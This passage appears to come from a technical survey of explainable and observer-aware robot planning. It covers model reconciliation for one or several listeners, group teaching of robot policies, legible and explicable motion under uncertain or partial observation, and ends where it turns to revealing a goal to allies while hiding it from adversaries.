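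A person with no interest in the model may only want to know which goals to give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses language models to mediate between a person and a planner. The person can ask, "How can I make the task solvable?" The answer lists sets of goals, and giving up every goal in any one set makes the task solvable. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so the list may need shortening.

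*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies an idea similar to landmarks to hybrid systems, which include continuous change. It finds waypoints that every plan must pass through and explains why a problem is unsolvable by identifying one that can't be reached. A planner's failure to find a plan for these systems doesn't prove that none exists, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* points out. The program therefore checks whether a system such as a rover can reach a waypoint within a set bound.

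### People who don't hold a simplified model

Leaving out facts can only remove obstacles, so everyone in the lattice expects every workable plan to succeed, and may expect some unworkable ones to succeed too. The commander who wrongly believed that the southern corridor was flooded doesn't fit, because she doubted a plan that works. If a user asks how the robot can perform a step whose precondition she thinks is false, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest introducing the fact she is asking about. This answers her question but doesn't use her doubt to infer what else she believes.

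A person's false beliefs can also make the robot misjudge what they know. Suppose the rover's operator knows about the battery but wrongly thinks it is full. She proposes driving straight to the vantage point, and the rover concludes that she hasn't considered the battery.

The explanation still works. Once she knows the battery's level and every way the actions use or change it, her foil fails whatever else she believes. Sreedharan and colleagues prove this for any set of false beliefs, provided that the lattice covers all the facts in the robot's model and the person's model contains no other facts. The robot then doesn't need to know her model at all, which is a stronger result than the conformant method gives.

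The drawback is a longer explanation. The operator was wrong only about the battery's level, but the rover also repeats the four updates about charging and using it. It may also have to tell her which actions don't involve the battery, in case she thinks that driving recharges it. According to the journal version, these explanations can be much larger than those of ordinary model reconciliation. In a domain like Sokoban, a person with one wrong belief might have to be given about fifty updates.

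An expert in another field is a harder case. Suppose a meteorologist suggests that the rover wait at its base because the storm is heading there. If the rover's model has no facts about how storms move, her model isn't a simplification of it, and the proof for false beliefs doesn't cover her case either. The rover would treat her plan as a mistake and tell her that it can collect dust only at the vantage point. She has good reason to reject this explanation and may be right. A robot that works with specialists needs a way to record suggestions that its model can't represent and pass them to someone who can judge them.

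The robot can sometimes detect that a person falls outside the lattice, because her foil fails even in the simplest model. This check is useful only if the designer has assumed everyone knows certain facts. If the lattice allows any fact to be missing, the simplest model has no preconditions and no goal, so every plan works in it.

Two of the systems described earlier, *Mind the Prompt* and *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate a user's skill or knowledge from evidence other than a foil. They do not require the person's model to be a simplification of the robot's, but they also do not guarantee that the explanation will defeat her foil. A designer could combine such an estimate with the lattice method by using it to choose between explanations that the lattice method has shown to work. When the rover's store is full, for example, it could justify its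 detour by citing either its battery or the samples it has to unload, whichever the operator is more likely to find familiar.

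## Explaining to several people at once

A rescue robot often works with more than one person. Even if it knows exactly what each person believes, an explanation that satisfies one may puzzle another. The conformant search can find a single explanation for the whole team, but a program first has to combine the team members' mental models into one annotated model.

### Merging the models

The merging rule comes from *Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017). A condition that appears in every listener's model becomes certain in the merged model, and a condition that appears in only some of them becomes possible. If preᵢ(a) is what listener i takes to be the preconditions of action a, then

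pre(a) = ⋂ preᵢ(a) and p̃re(a) = ⋃ preᵢ(a) \ ⋂ preᵢ(a).

The same rule applies to effects, initial facts and goal facts. The paper leaves out disagreements about action costs, which an annotated model can't represent.

Every listener's model belongs to the completion set of the merged model, so an explanation that works for the whole set works for everyone on the team. But the merged model doesn't record who holds a belief or how many people do. If one listener in twenty doubts a fact, the merged model treats that fact as only possible, just as it would if the team were evenly split.

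### A commander outside and a teammate inside

In 2018, Sreedharan and colleagues worked through a case with two listeners. A robot at P1 has to collect data at P5, but first it needs tools from a teammate inside the building, who starts at P10 and can walk to meet it. A commander supervises from outside. The teammate and the commander are both wrong about which paths are open.

| Path | In reality | Commander believes | Teammate believes | Clear in the merged model? |
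|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P9 | blocked | clear | clear | certainly |
| P2 to P3 | clear | blocked | blocked | certainly not |
| P4 to P5 | clear | clear | blocked | possibly |

They expect different plans. The commander expects the robot to go through P9 to fetch the tools at P10, then go through P4 to P5. The teammate expects to hand over the tools at P9, after which the robot would take the long way round through P6, P7 and P8. The robot actually plans to meet the teammate at P4 and then go on to P5.

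The conformant search returns three updates:

- The path from P4 to P5 is clear.
- The path from P1 to P9 is not clear.
- The path from P2 to P3 is clear.

Only the teammate needs the update about P4 and P5, because the commander already knows that path is clear. The other two updates are new to both of them and explain why the handover should happen at P4. Separate explanations would give the commander two updates and the teammate three. The common message is no longer than the teammate's explanation, but it includes one update the commander doesn't need.

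The paper's model stores "clear" and "collapsed" as separate facts, so this one disagreement produces two possible conditions and therefore four possible models, even though there are only two people. In one of the extra models, the path from P4 to P5 is both clear and collapsed, and in the other it is neither. The extra models don't lengthen the explanation here, but they can in other cases.

### Combinations of beliefs that nobody holds

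In the earlier example, a robot takes the long way round because its shortcut leads through two shut doors. Now there are two listeners. The commander thinks only the second door is shut, and a medic thinks only the first is. Since one shut door is enough to block the shortcut, neither expects the robot to take it, and the robot doesn't need to say anything.

Merging the two models makes both doors possibly open. The program then has to satisfy four listeners, two of whom don't exist.

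| Who believes this | First door | Second door | Expects the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the commander | open | shut | no |
| the medic | shut | open | no |
| nobody | shut | shut | no |
| nobody | open | open | yes |

The last row is the most relaxed model, Mₘₐₓ. It requires the robot to announce that one of the doors is shut, even though one listener already knows this and it makes no difference to the plan for the other.

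The number of unnecessary updates has no fixed limit. With ten such shortcuts, each behind its own pair of doors, the merged model would require ten updates even though no explanation is needed. The number of models that nobody holds also grows quickly. If three people disagree about ten facts, merging their models produces 1,024 possible models, of which they hold at most three.

Passing the merged test is therefore sufficient but not necessary for every listener to accept the plan. To find the shortest common message, a designer can keep the listeners' models separate, apply each candidate set of updates to all of them, and check the plan in each. With n listeners, this takes up to n optimality checks per candidate instead of one. That is practical for a small team, and the program can try the merged test first and check the individual models only when a candidate fails it.

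However, a real listener can come to hold the imaginary listener's beliefs. If the commander tells the medic that the first door is open and he believes her, he will think both doors are open and wonder why the robot is avoiding the shortcut. The merged completion set contains every mixture of the listeners' beliefs on the points they disagree about, so a conformant explanation still works if they adopt each other's beliefs, as long as nobody persuades them to reject its updates. The extra update about the door is therefore useful only if the two might talk to each other, for example over a shared radio channel.

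### One message for all or a message for each

Sreedharan and colleagues leave it to the designer to choose between one explanation for everyone and tailored explanations, depending on the task and on how the robot and the people work together.

The length of the messages depends on whether we count what the robot sends or what people have to listen to. If n listeners share two errors and each also has one of their own, everyone needs three corrections, and nobody's correction creates a new problem for anyone else.

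| Method | Messages | Updates sent | Updates heard, all listeners together | With ten listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message for all | 1 | n + 2 | n(n + 2) | 12 sent, 120 heard |
| A message for each | n | 3n | 3n | 30 sent, 30 heard |
| Shared errors to all, the rest individually | n + 1 | n + 2 | 3n | 12 sent, 30 heard |

The common message saves sending time, but everyone has to listen to everyone else's corrections. If sending an update takes s times as much effort as listening to one, the common message is better than separate ones for a team of n people only when s is greater than n/2. For a team of ten, sending must take more than five times as much effort as listening.

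The mixed method does best on both counts. With the commander and the teammate, the robot could tell them together about the two paths they are both wrong about, and then tell him alone about the path from P4 to P5. It would send three updates, and the two people would hear five in total, compared with the six they would hear with the common message. The drawback is that the robot has to contact people individually as well as together.

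A common message also doesn't always save computing time. In the earlier comparison with sixteen possible models, the single search was about three times as fast as sixteen separate ones. But two people who disagree about four facts also produce sixteen possible models, and explaining to each person separately takes only two searches. At the average time per search, those two would take less than half as long as the single search. On these figures, a common message saves computing time only for teams of about five or more, though search times vary widely.

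Tailored messages can also fail when one person overhears a message meant for another. In the building with the locked doors, the keycard update that commander B needed made the plan look wrong to commander A. If the two are colleagues, A could overhear that update, so the robot should give them both the conformant explanation.

Sometimes the listeners have to coordinate with each other as well as accept the plan. The teammate has to walk to P4, and the commander may need to direct others around him. If both hear the same message together, each also knows that the other heard it, which separate messages alone don't achieve. Sreedharan and colleagues present the common explanation as a way to establish common ground.

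That common ground covers only what the robot mentions. After hearing that the first door is shut, the medic still thinks the second is open and the commander still thinks it is shut. They agree about the robot's plan but may disagree about the next task. If the team will keep using the same map, the robot probably needs to settle every disagreement that could matter later, which may take many more updates than explaining the plan.

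Private information is a reason to send people separate messages. A conformant explanation is guaranteed to exist only if the robot can mention any relevant fact, and a message for everyone can contain only what everyone may hear. For example, if the robot is avoiding a corridor because of an injured person whose condition is confidential, it may be able to explain the detour to the medic but not to a volunteer. If no other true fact justifies the detour, the robot should tell the volunteer that it can't give the reason.

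If satisfying everyone would take too long, the robot could also explain the plan to only some of the listeners, as the 2017 paper suggests. Whom to leave out then depends on what each person has to do. With time for only two updates, the robot could satisfy the commander, but the teammate, who has to bring the tools to P4, would still think the robot couldn't get from P4 to P5.

Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrated the two-listener case on a robot. The user studies in their 2021 article simulated only the commander's interface, so they provide no evidence about how a group reacts to a shared explanation.

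### Teaching a group how a robot decides

Research on machine teaching comes closer to testing groups. In machine teaching, a program chooses examples that help a learner understand something quickly. To teach people how a robot makes decisions, the program shows them the robot's behaviour, and they work out what it is trying to achieve. Researchers model people's reasoning here as inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring an agent's rewards and penalties from what it does.

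Most of this work teaches one person at a time. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) tested people during the lesson and chose further demonstrations to suit their current understanding. In a user study, this reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43 per cent compared with a baseline. Regret is how much worse their predicted behaviour was than the robot's best.

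With several learners, a single demonstration may not be enough. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, give an example with two learners who should learn the same goals but have different abilities. One can always reach the larger of two rewards, while the other usually fails at the first step and does better to settle for the smaller one. A demonstration of going for the larger reward teaches the first learner correctly but misleads the second. Lopes and Melo prove that two learners need different demonstrations whenever the same goals call for different behaviour from them.

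Model reconciliation avoids this problem because the robot states the facts directly. People who watch a demonstration interpret it using what they already believe, so the same demonstration can teach them different things.

Results are better for simpler concepts. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* considers students who all see the same examples but start from different points and learn at different rates. A teacher who knows exactly how the students learn can teach the whole class with O(min{d, N} log 1/ε) examples, where d is the number of dimensions of the problem, N is the number of students and ε is the error allowed. Once the class has d students, adding more doesn't raise this bound.

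In *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2023) proposed two ways to represent the beliefs of a team that has to understand a robot. Common belief covers the reward functions that fit everyone's test answers, and joint belief covers those that fit at least one person's. Jayaraman and colleagues also planned a study with people.

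Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robot Minds*, then tested the idea on simulated learners. Their robot delivers items to an emergency team, which has to learn how the robot weighs crossing rubble, recharging its battery and taking extra steps. In each round, all the learners see the same demonstrations, take the same tests and receive feedback. The teacher moves on to a new trade-off only when everyone has learned the current one.

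The simulation compared five ways of choosing the demonstrations:

- for the learner who currently knows least
- for the learner who currently knows most
- for the team's common belief
- for the team's joint belief
- for each learner separately, one after another

Each simulated team had three learners, in every possible mix of novices and proficient learners. The researchers ran 15 teams for each combination of method and mix, 300 in all. They estimated the learners' abilities from an earlier study with people. On average, novices put 70 per cent of their belief on reward functions that fitted a demonstration, and proficient learners 81 per cent.

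| Average result | Taught as a group | Taught separately |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of teaching per team | 7.67 | 17.13 |
| Knowledge at the end, from 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The difference in knowledge wasn't statistically significant. Group teaching took less than half as many rounds as separate teaching, but all three learners attended every round. If the figure for separate teaching is the total for three learners taught in turn, as the design implies, each learner taught separately attended only about 5.7 rounds. Group teaching therefore saved the robot's time but took more of each learner's, the same trade-off as with a common message.

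The choice among the four group methods had no significant overall effect on the number of rounds or on final knowledge. The mix of learners affected both, with more proficient teams needing fewer rounds and ending with more knowledge. The method did affect knowledge when all three learners had the same proficiency. Demonstrations based on the team's belief worked better for proficient learners, and those based on one learner's belief worked better for novices. Mixed teams showed similar trends that weren't significant. Jayaraman and colleagues recommend estimating people's proficiency during the lesson and adapting the method to it, which seems sensible but goes beyond what they tested.

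All the simulated learners started with the same knowledge and differed only in how well they learned, so the experiment provides little evidence about a team whose members hold different false beliefs. It also covered only one task, and the learners couldn't talk to each other.

More recent studies leave most of this gap open. *Socratic* (2025) describes an AI coach for teams, but each team in its first study had only one human member. Forty people each worked with a robot teammate and labelled their own intentions, such as which box they would pick up next, to provide training data. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also builds on the model of a single learner.

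*Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) analysed 610 explanations that a language model gave for its decisions about when robots should intervene in a group. Most were about the group's progress, balanced participation or fairness. The study didn't test whether the people in the groups could understand the explanations.

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) has a better design for studying a common message. Listeners receive the same request for help from a robot, but "experts" and "novices" see different visual information about the task. The researchers measure whether each listener carries out the requested action. This can show how much the success of a fixed message depends on what the listener already knows, although the novices lack information and don't necessarily believe anything false.

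## Acting so that uncertain or several observers understand

A robot can also make itself understood by the way it moves. If the commander can follow its position on a screen, she may infer from an early swing to the left that it is heading for the left-hand room. To plan such behaviour, the robot has to predict how each step will change what she believes.

### Rewarding the robot for what the observer believes

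Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, describe a general model for this, the observer-aware Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward for an action depends on the state of the world. Here it can also depend on what an observer believes about the robot. The model is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩:

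- S is the set of states, A the set of actions and ι the initial state.
- T gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another.
- γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.
- Θ is a set of types, such as the goals the robot might have.
- B turns the history of states and actions into the observer's belief b, which gives each type a probability.
- R(s, a, b) is the reward for taking action a in state s when the observer's belief is b.

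The robot knows its own type. The belief b is its prediction of what the observer thinks.

B can be any rule, but Miura and Zilberstein mostly use Bayes' rule. When the robot takes action a in state s and ends up in s′, the observer's new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ T(s, a, s′ | θ) × π(a | s, θ) × b(θ).

The term π(a | s, θ) is the probability the observer assigns to a robot of type θ taking action a in state s. It is proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a | θ)), where Q* is the highest total reward such a robot could expect if it takes that action. With a higher β, the observer expects the robot to make fewer mistakes.

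Suppose a robot in a maze is heading for A or B, and the observer gives each goal a probability of 0.5. In one of the paper's mazes, she expects the first step to be south with a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. A step south is unlikely for either goal but less likely for B, so seeing one raises her belief in A to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.05) ≈ 0.62.

### Rewards for the three kinds of behaviour

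For legible behaviour, the reward can be minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true type:

R = −√(Σ (b(θ) − b*(θ))²),

where b* is 1 for the true type and 0 for the others. In the maze, the step south reduces the penalty from 0.71 to 0.54.

For explicable behaviour, the designer adds a type θ₀ for a robot that acts at random and sets R = −b(θ₀). The robot then loses more reward the more strongly the observer believes it is acting at random.

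Predictability is harder to express. One option is to give every possible path its own type, but the number of paths grows exponentially. Another is to maximise the task's ordinary reward, which assumes that people expect efficient behaviour.

Legible plans can look odd. In one example, a robot has to stack blocks to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks it may be spelling RAMS. The most efficient first move is to lift S out of the way, but both words need that move. The most legible plan puts R on top of A first, which makes RAMS harder to build than ARMS. In another example, the observer doubts that the robot can handle an oddly shaped block, so the robot picks the block up and puts it down again. With no other reward, it could repeat this forever.

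Combining rewards limits such behaviour. With the legibility reward alone, the robot in the maze takes a wide detour to the south, which also makes it look more like a random agent. The detour shrinks when Miura and Zilberstein add the explicability reward.

### How hard the planning is

The most general model for this kind of planning is an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which each agent reasons about the other's beliefs and actions. Miura and Zilberstein show that it reduces to theirs under five assumptions:

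1. The observer only watches.
2. The robot knows how she forms her beliefs.
3. She sees every state and action.
4. The robot sees every state too.
5. The reward depends on her beliefs as described above.

The second assumption fails when the robot is unsure what the commander believes.

Even the simpler model is hard to solve. Miura and Zilberstein ask whether some policy achieves at least a given value within a given number of steps. For a Bayesian observer, this question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. The proof uses the observer's belief as a record of the robot's earlier choices. Because the reward depends on that record, the robot can't choose its next step from its position alone. The problem remains NP-hard even if each action has only one possible result and the robot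 must always do the same thing in the same state. The general model is harder still, and researchers consider it doubly exponential.

Miura and Zilberstein tested AO*, which is an exact search, and UCT, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many runs. They used problems involving mazes, block-stacking and a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. With a limit of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, AO* failed on some of the maze and car problems. UCT improved on the ordinary efficient policy in every problem except one, where that policy was already the most explicable. The most legible policy for showing that the car had noticed the pedestrian was to brake immediately until it stopped.

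UCT gives no guarantee after a fixed number of simulations. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) provide two algorithms that do have guarantees. One of them, even when stopped early, performs about as well as the earlier approach. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein let the robot use messages as well as actions to influence the observer's belief.

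### When the observer sees only part of the scene

A commander outside the building may see the robot only when it passes a camera. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the model to this case. It adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and a rule, O, that gives the probability of each observation after an action. The robot still knows everything, including what the observer has seen.

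They also replace the fixed type with a target variable Ψ, whose value, φ(s, a, s′), can change at every step. The target can be the robot's goal, its next action or its next position, so the model handles predictability without listing whole paths. At each step, the observer guesses the action or position she thinks most likely, and the penalty is the probability that her guess is wrong.

Because the observer doesn't always know where the robot is, she keeps a belief about the whole state. After an observation o, it becomes

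b′(s′) ∝ Σₐ O(o | a, s′) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) π(a | s) b(s).

Not seeing the robot is also evidence about its goal. If a robot heading for the middle room would probably have passed the camera by now, its absence makes that goal less likely.

To solve the problem, Lepers and colleagues treat each pair of a true state and an observer's belief as one state of an ordinary decision process. There are infinitely many such pairs, so they use heuristic search value iteration. This algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the value of each pair it reaches. It simulates runs that follow the optimistic estimate, concentrates on pairs where the two estimates differ most, and updates both. In the experiments, it stopped when the estimates for the starting point were within 0.001 of each other, or after an hour. The extended problem is also PSPACE-complete for Bayesian observers.

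The tests used grid mazes in which the observer could see only some of the cells. In one maze, the robot had three possible goals and had to cross a single visible row to reach any of them. With the legibility reward and the left-hand goal, it went to the leftmost visible cell and returned to it several times before moving on. Each appearance made the observer more certain of the goal, and the robot would benefit from that certainty during the long hidden stretch ahead. In a smaller maze with a short final stretch, it went straight to the goal after being seen. With the explicability reward, the robot crossed the first maze's visible row in the middle, which was consistent with all three goals.

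A less reliable camera can change the robot's route. In another maze, the robot took the shortest path when the observer always saw it in visible cells, but took a longer path with more visible cells when she saw it there only half the time.

The predictability test shows why the reward must be designed carefully. When the robot had to make only its next action predictable, it went to a hidden corner and kept choosing "down". The observer thought the robot was somewhere else, where "down" was the sensible move, so she guessed right every time, but the robot never reached its goal. Adding a small penalty for each move solved the problem.

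The table compares observer-aware behaviour with the most efficient policy. Lower figures are better.

| Test | Total penalty, efficient | Total penalty, observer-aware | Movement cost, efficient | Movement cost, observer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | 4.12 | 3.59 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Legibility, middle goal | 3.56 | 3.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Legibility, unreliable camera | 3.26 | 3.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
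| Explicability | 1.51 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Predictable actions | 3.41 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Predictable positions | 8.40 | 2.46 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Legibility improved the least, by 7 to 13 per cent, and raised the cost of movement by 15 to 64 per cent. Explicable behaviour and predictable actions added almost nothing to it, because the robot could choose among routes of similar length. Lepers and colleagues emphasise larger improvements over a second baseline, but the robot in that baseline sometimes makes random mistakes, so the efficient policy is a fairer comparison. All the observers were simulated.

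A robot can also update an observer's model by moving. Lepers and colleagues describe an office where the observer doesn't know which doors are locked. The robot leaves her view and reappears at a place it could reach only by going through two of the doors, which shows her that both are unlocked. They didn't test this case, but it suggests that a rescue robot could sometimes correct the commander's map without interrupting her.

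### What legibility costs in plan length

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measured the overhead of legibility on a wider range of tasks. They cite nothing later than 2020 and don't compare their method with observer-aware decision processes.

Their program uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal, then chooses the one with the best balance of legibility and length. To score a plan, it predicts what an observer would infer after each step. For each candidate goal, it divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that contains the actions seen so far. Costs of 10 and 12, for example, give a score of 10/12 ≈ 0.83. Goals with higher scores become more probable, and a plan is more legible when the true goal stands out early and clearly.

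The program calculates legibility using the observer's model and length using the robot's model. In the paper's rescue example, the commander's map shows no obstacles. The robot's most legible route crosses some, because in her model that route best distinguishes the true room from the others.

Persiani and Hellström tested nine planning domains with ten problems each and four possible goals per problem. The table gives the results for an observer who notices every action, with 200 candidate plans. A value of 1.3 means 30 per cent more than the optimal plan. (The caption of the published table swaps legibility and length, but the formulas show which is which.)

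| Domain | Legibility, no length penalty | Length, no length penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Block-stacking | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
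| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the campus tasks, plans only 10 per cent longer were much more legible. On the grid tasks, even with the small penalty, plans were 22 per cent longer for no visible gain. In block-stacking, the robot could repeat loops of actions that kept indicating its goal, which made the plans more than six times as long. A penalty ten times larger removed nearly all the extra length but also nearly all the gain in legibility.

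Persiani and Hellström conclude that the robot could always become more legible by using a longer plan, but the intrusion-detection result contradicts this. The gains are ratios of scores, so a value of 3.08 doesn't mean that people would recognise the goal three times as often. The study had no human participants.

The benefit depends on what the observer notices. When the researchers hid 80 per cent of the actions and details from the simulated observer, the gain on logistics tasks fell from 3.08 to 1.15, although the plans were still 44 per cent longer than necessary. In the grid domain, plans became 2.59 times as long for a gain of only 12 per cent. A robot should probably check whether anyone is paying attention before it chooses a longer plan.

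### When the robot doesn't know what the observer expects

All these methods need one prediction of how the observer will interpret the robot. If the robot has a list of possible mental models instead, it can work out how odd a plan π would look in each one. A simple measure of this mismatch is

d(π, M) = C(π, M) − C*(M),

the extra cost of the plan compared with the best plan in that model. The robot can then minimise the average mismatch, Σ p(M) d(π, M), or the worst mismatch, max d(π, M). It needs an upper limit on d, because a plan that looks impossible in even one model would otherwise have an infinite mismatch on both measures.

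In one version of the small building, the middle route is permanently blocked. The southern route has six moves. The northern route has two, but the robot must also clear rubble at a cost of 4. Either route therefore costs 6.

The commander knows about the middle route but thinks the rubble costs only 1 to clear. A medic thinks it costs 6 and that the middle route is open and takes two moves.

| Route | Cost to commander's mind | Cost to medic's mind | Commander's mismatch | Medic's mismatch | Average | Worst |
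|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 | 6 |
| South | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |

A robot that minimises the average goes north, while one that minimises the worst case goes south.

The same figures apply to a single observer who may hold either model. If she holds the commander's model with probability p, the average mismatch is 6(1 − p) for the northern route and 4 − p for the southern one, so north is better when p is above 0.4. Over many missions with different observers, most of them would then see a sensible route. With two observers, however, weighting them equally means deciding that their confusion matters equally. The average does not show that the medic will be badly puzzled every time.

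The choice also depends on how much mismatch people tolerate. If any mismatch above 2 confuses them, the northern route satisfies one person and the southern route satisfies nobody. If they tolerate a mismatch of up to 4, the southern route satisfies both. The designer can't work out this limit from the mismatch itself and has to find it by watching people.

Explaining may work better here. If the robot tells both people that the middle route is blocked and that the rubble costs 4 to clear, then both routes cost 6 in everyone's model and either is optimal.

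A designer could average over possible observers in an observer-aware decision process by predicting a separate belief for each one and averaging the rewards. The weights wouldn't change during the plan, because an observer who only watches gives the robot no evidence about which model is hers. With a short list of models, the problem should stay in PSPACE by the same argument as before. If she could react, the robot would learn about her model during the plan and would need interactive planning, which is harder.

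### An observer who considers several explanations

An observer may also be unsure which model of the robot is correct. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a person who considers several models and updates the probability of each as she watches the robot. One of these models, M⁰, stands for "none of the above". It gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood, so it gains probability when the robot does something unexpected under all her other models.

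The explicability of the behaviour seen so far is proportional to

Σ P(M | behaviour), over all models M except M⁰.

Legibility counts only the observer's models that have the right value for what the robot is trying to show, such as its goal. Predictability is the probability that she gives to the robot's actual next steps, taking all her models into account.

The robot's best choice can depend on whether the observer is undecided between models or the robot is merely unsure which one she holds. Suppose one person in the small building gives the commander's model and the medic's model a prior probability of 0.45 each, and M⁰ the remaining 0.1. She expects a route of cost c with probability proportional to e⁻ᶜ. If the robot goes north, the probability of M⁰ falls to about 0.07, because that route is likely under the commander's model. If it goes south, the probability rises to 0.53, because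 that route is unlikely under both the commander's and the medic's models. The robot should therefore go north. If the same two models belonged to two people who were each certain, a cautious robot would go south.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested three predictions with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They kept only those who answered a control question correctly.

The first prediction was that a robot's plan looks odder when more good alternatives were available, even if the plan is no further from the best one. Twenty-two people rated the same kind of detour on two maps, from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The average was 8.2 on the map with more alternatives and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). This supports the prediction, but the effect was small and the study excluded 12 of 34 people because of the control question.

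The second was that behaviour is equally explicable whether it fits one model or several. Thirty-two people saw an office robot whose path could lead to coffee or mail, and 31 saw one whose path could lead only to coffee. Average surprise on a seven-point scale was 2.2 in the first group and 1.9 in the second, which wasn't a significant difference (p = 0.4). With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of behaviour are equally explicable.

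The third prediction was that inexplicable behaviour can't be legible. Older legibility scores are calculated as if the observer were certain that the goal is on her list, so they can favour an absurd detour if it rules out every other goal on the list. The researchers showed people a detour that made it impossible for the robot to reach the mail, and mentioned that it might have other tasks. Of 30 people, 27 thought its goal was neither the mail nor the coffee. When the robot took a more ordinary path to the coffee, 28 of 31 recognised the goal. The difference is large enough to be convincing, but the scene also contained a plant and a bin, so some people may have thought of a specific new goal instead of concluding that they didn't understand the robot.

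Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, turn the account into a general planning problem. The robot minimises a cost that can depend on all the models the person considers and on how her beliefs change as it acts. They point out that earlier work on explicable behaviour assumed she had only one explicit model. Neither version of the paper includes a planner.

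Miura and Zilberstein's explicability reward uses the same idea, with the random type θ₀ in place of M⁰. Their method can therefore plan for one observer who considers several explanations, provided the robot knows these explanations and how probable she finds each one. None of these papers gives a method for planning explicable behaviour when the robot is unsure which of several models its observer holds, and none compares average with worst-case mismatch in a study with people. Under that uncertainty, methods for choosing explanations are much better developed than methods for choosing behaviour.

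### Viewers in different places

People who agree about the task can still interpret a movement differently because they see it from different angles. If a robot arm swings 10 cm to the side as it reaches forward, someone looking along the direction of the reach sees all 10 cm. To someone whose line of sight is 80 degrees away from that direction, the swing looks less than 2 cm wide.

*Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (Faria, 2023) describes how a robot can mislead two customers who stand close together and ask it to fill their glasses. The robot takes the most direct path to one glass, which passes near both. Each customer thinks it is their turn and moves their glass to help, and the glasses collide.

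To make a robot's movement legible to several people at once, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, calculate its legibility from each person's viewpoint and maximise the average. They tested the method in simulation and in a user study. According to Faria's thesis, people understood the robot's intentions better with this method than with one designed for a single viewer.

Faria and colleagues also write that the movements let each person understand the robot more quickly and confidently. Maximising average legibility can't guarantee this. If one movement has legibility scores of 0.9 and 0.3 for two viewers, and another scores 0.55 for both, the first has the higher average. Choosing it may be acceptable if the second viewer is only a bystander, but if the robot is carrying hot soup past her, the designer should probably maximise the lowest score instead.

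Faria's thesis also applies legibility to a robot's choice of actions. A warehouse robot taking the shortest route to one item may pass others on its list, and a colleague may wonder why it didn't pick them up. The thesis presents a planning method that balances efficiency against how clearly the actions reveal the goal. It reports that the method helped people infer the robot's intentions and made teamwork more efficient.

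When a robot moves around a room, some people may not see it move. *Now You See It* (2021) proposes experiments in a restaurant, where every guest has a different view. The robot would have to work out who can see it, balance the needs of those who can, and decide how much efficiency to give up for clarity. The paper reports no results.

Giving a robot waiter a separate observation rule for each guest would combine these ideas with the model of Lepers and colleagues. The robot could then account for the fact that a swing to the left informs the guests by the window but not those behind the pillar. It could also make its goal clear to one table while revealing almost nothing to another, which is undesirable in a restaurant but useful when some of the observers are opponents.

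## Showing a goal to allies while hiding it from adversaries

A robot may be able to reveal its goal to an ally and hide it from an adversary when the two watch the same plan through different sensors, much as a footballer's feint can fool an opponent and signal to a teammate. The planning methods for this were developed from earlier ones for a single observer.

### One observer, friendly or hostile

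*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats hiding a goal and revealing it as two versions of one problem. The observer knows the robot's planning model and a list of n candidate goals, but not which one is the true goal. She observes the robot's actions only through a sensor model O, which gives her a symbol for each action and the state it leads to. Different actions can produce the same symbol. For example, she may learn that the robot has lifted a block off another block, but not which block.

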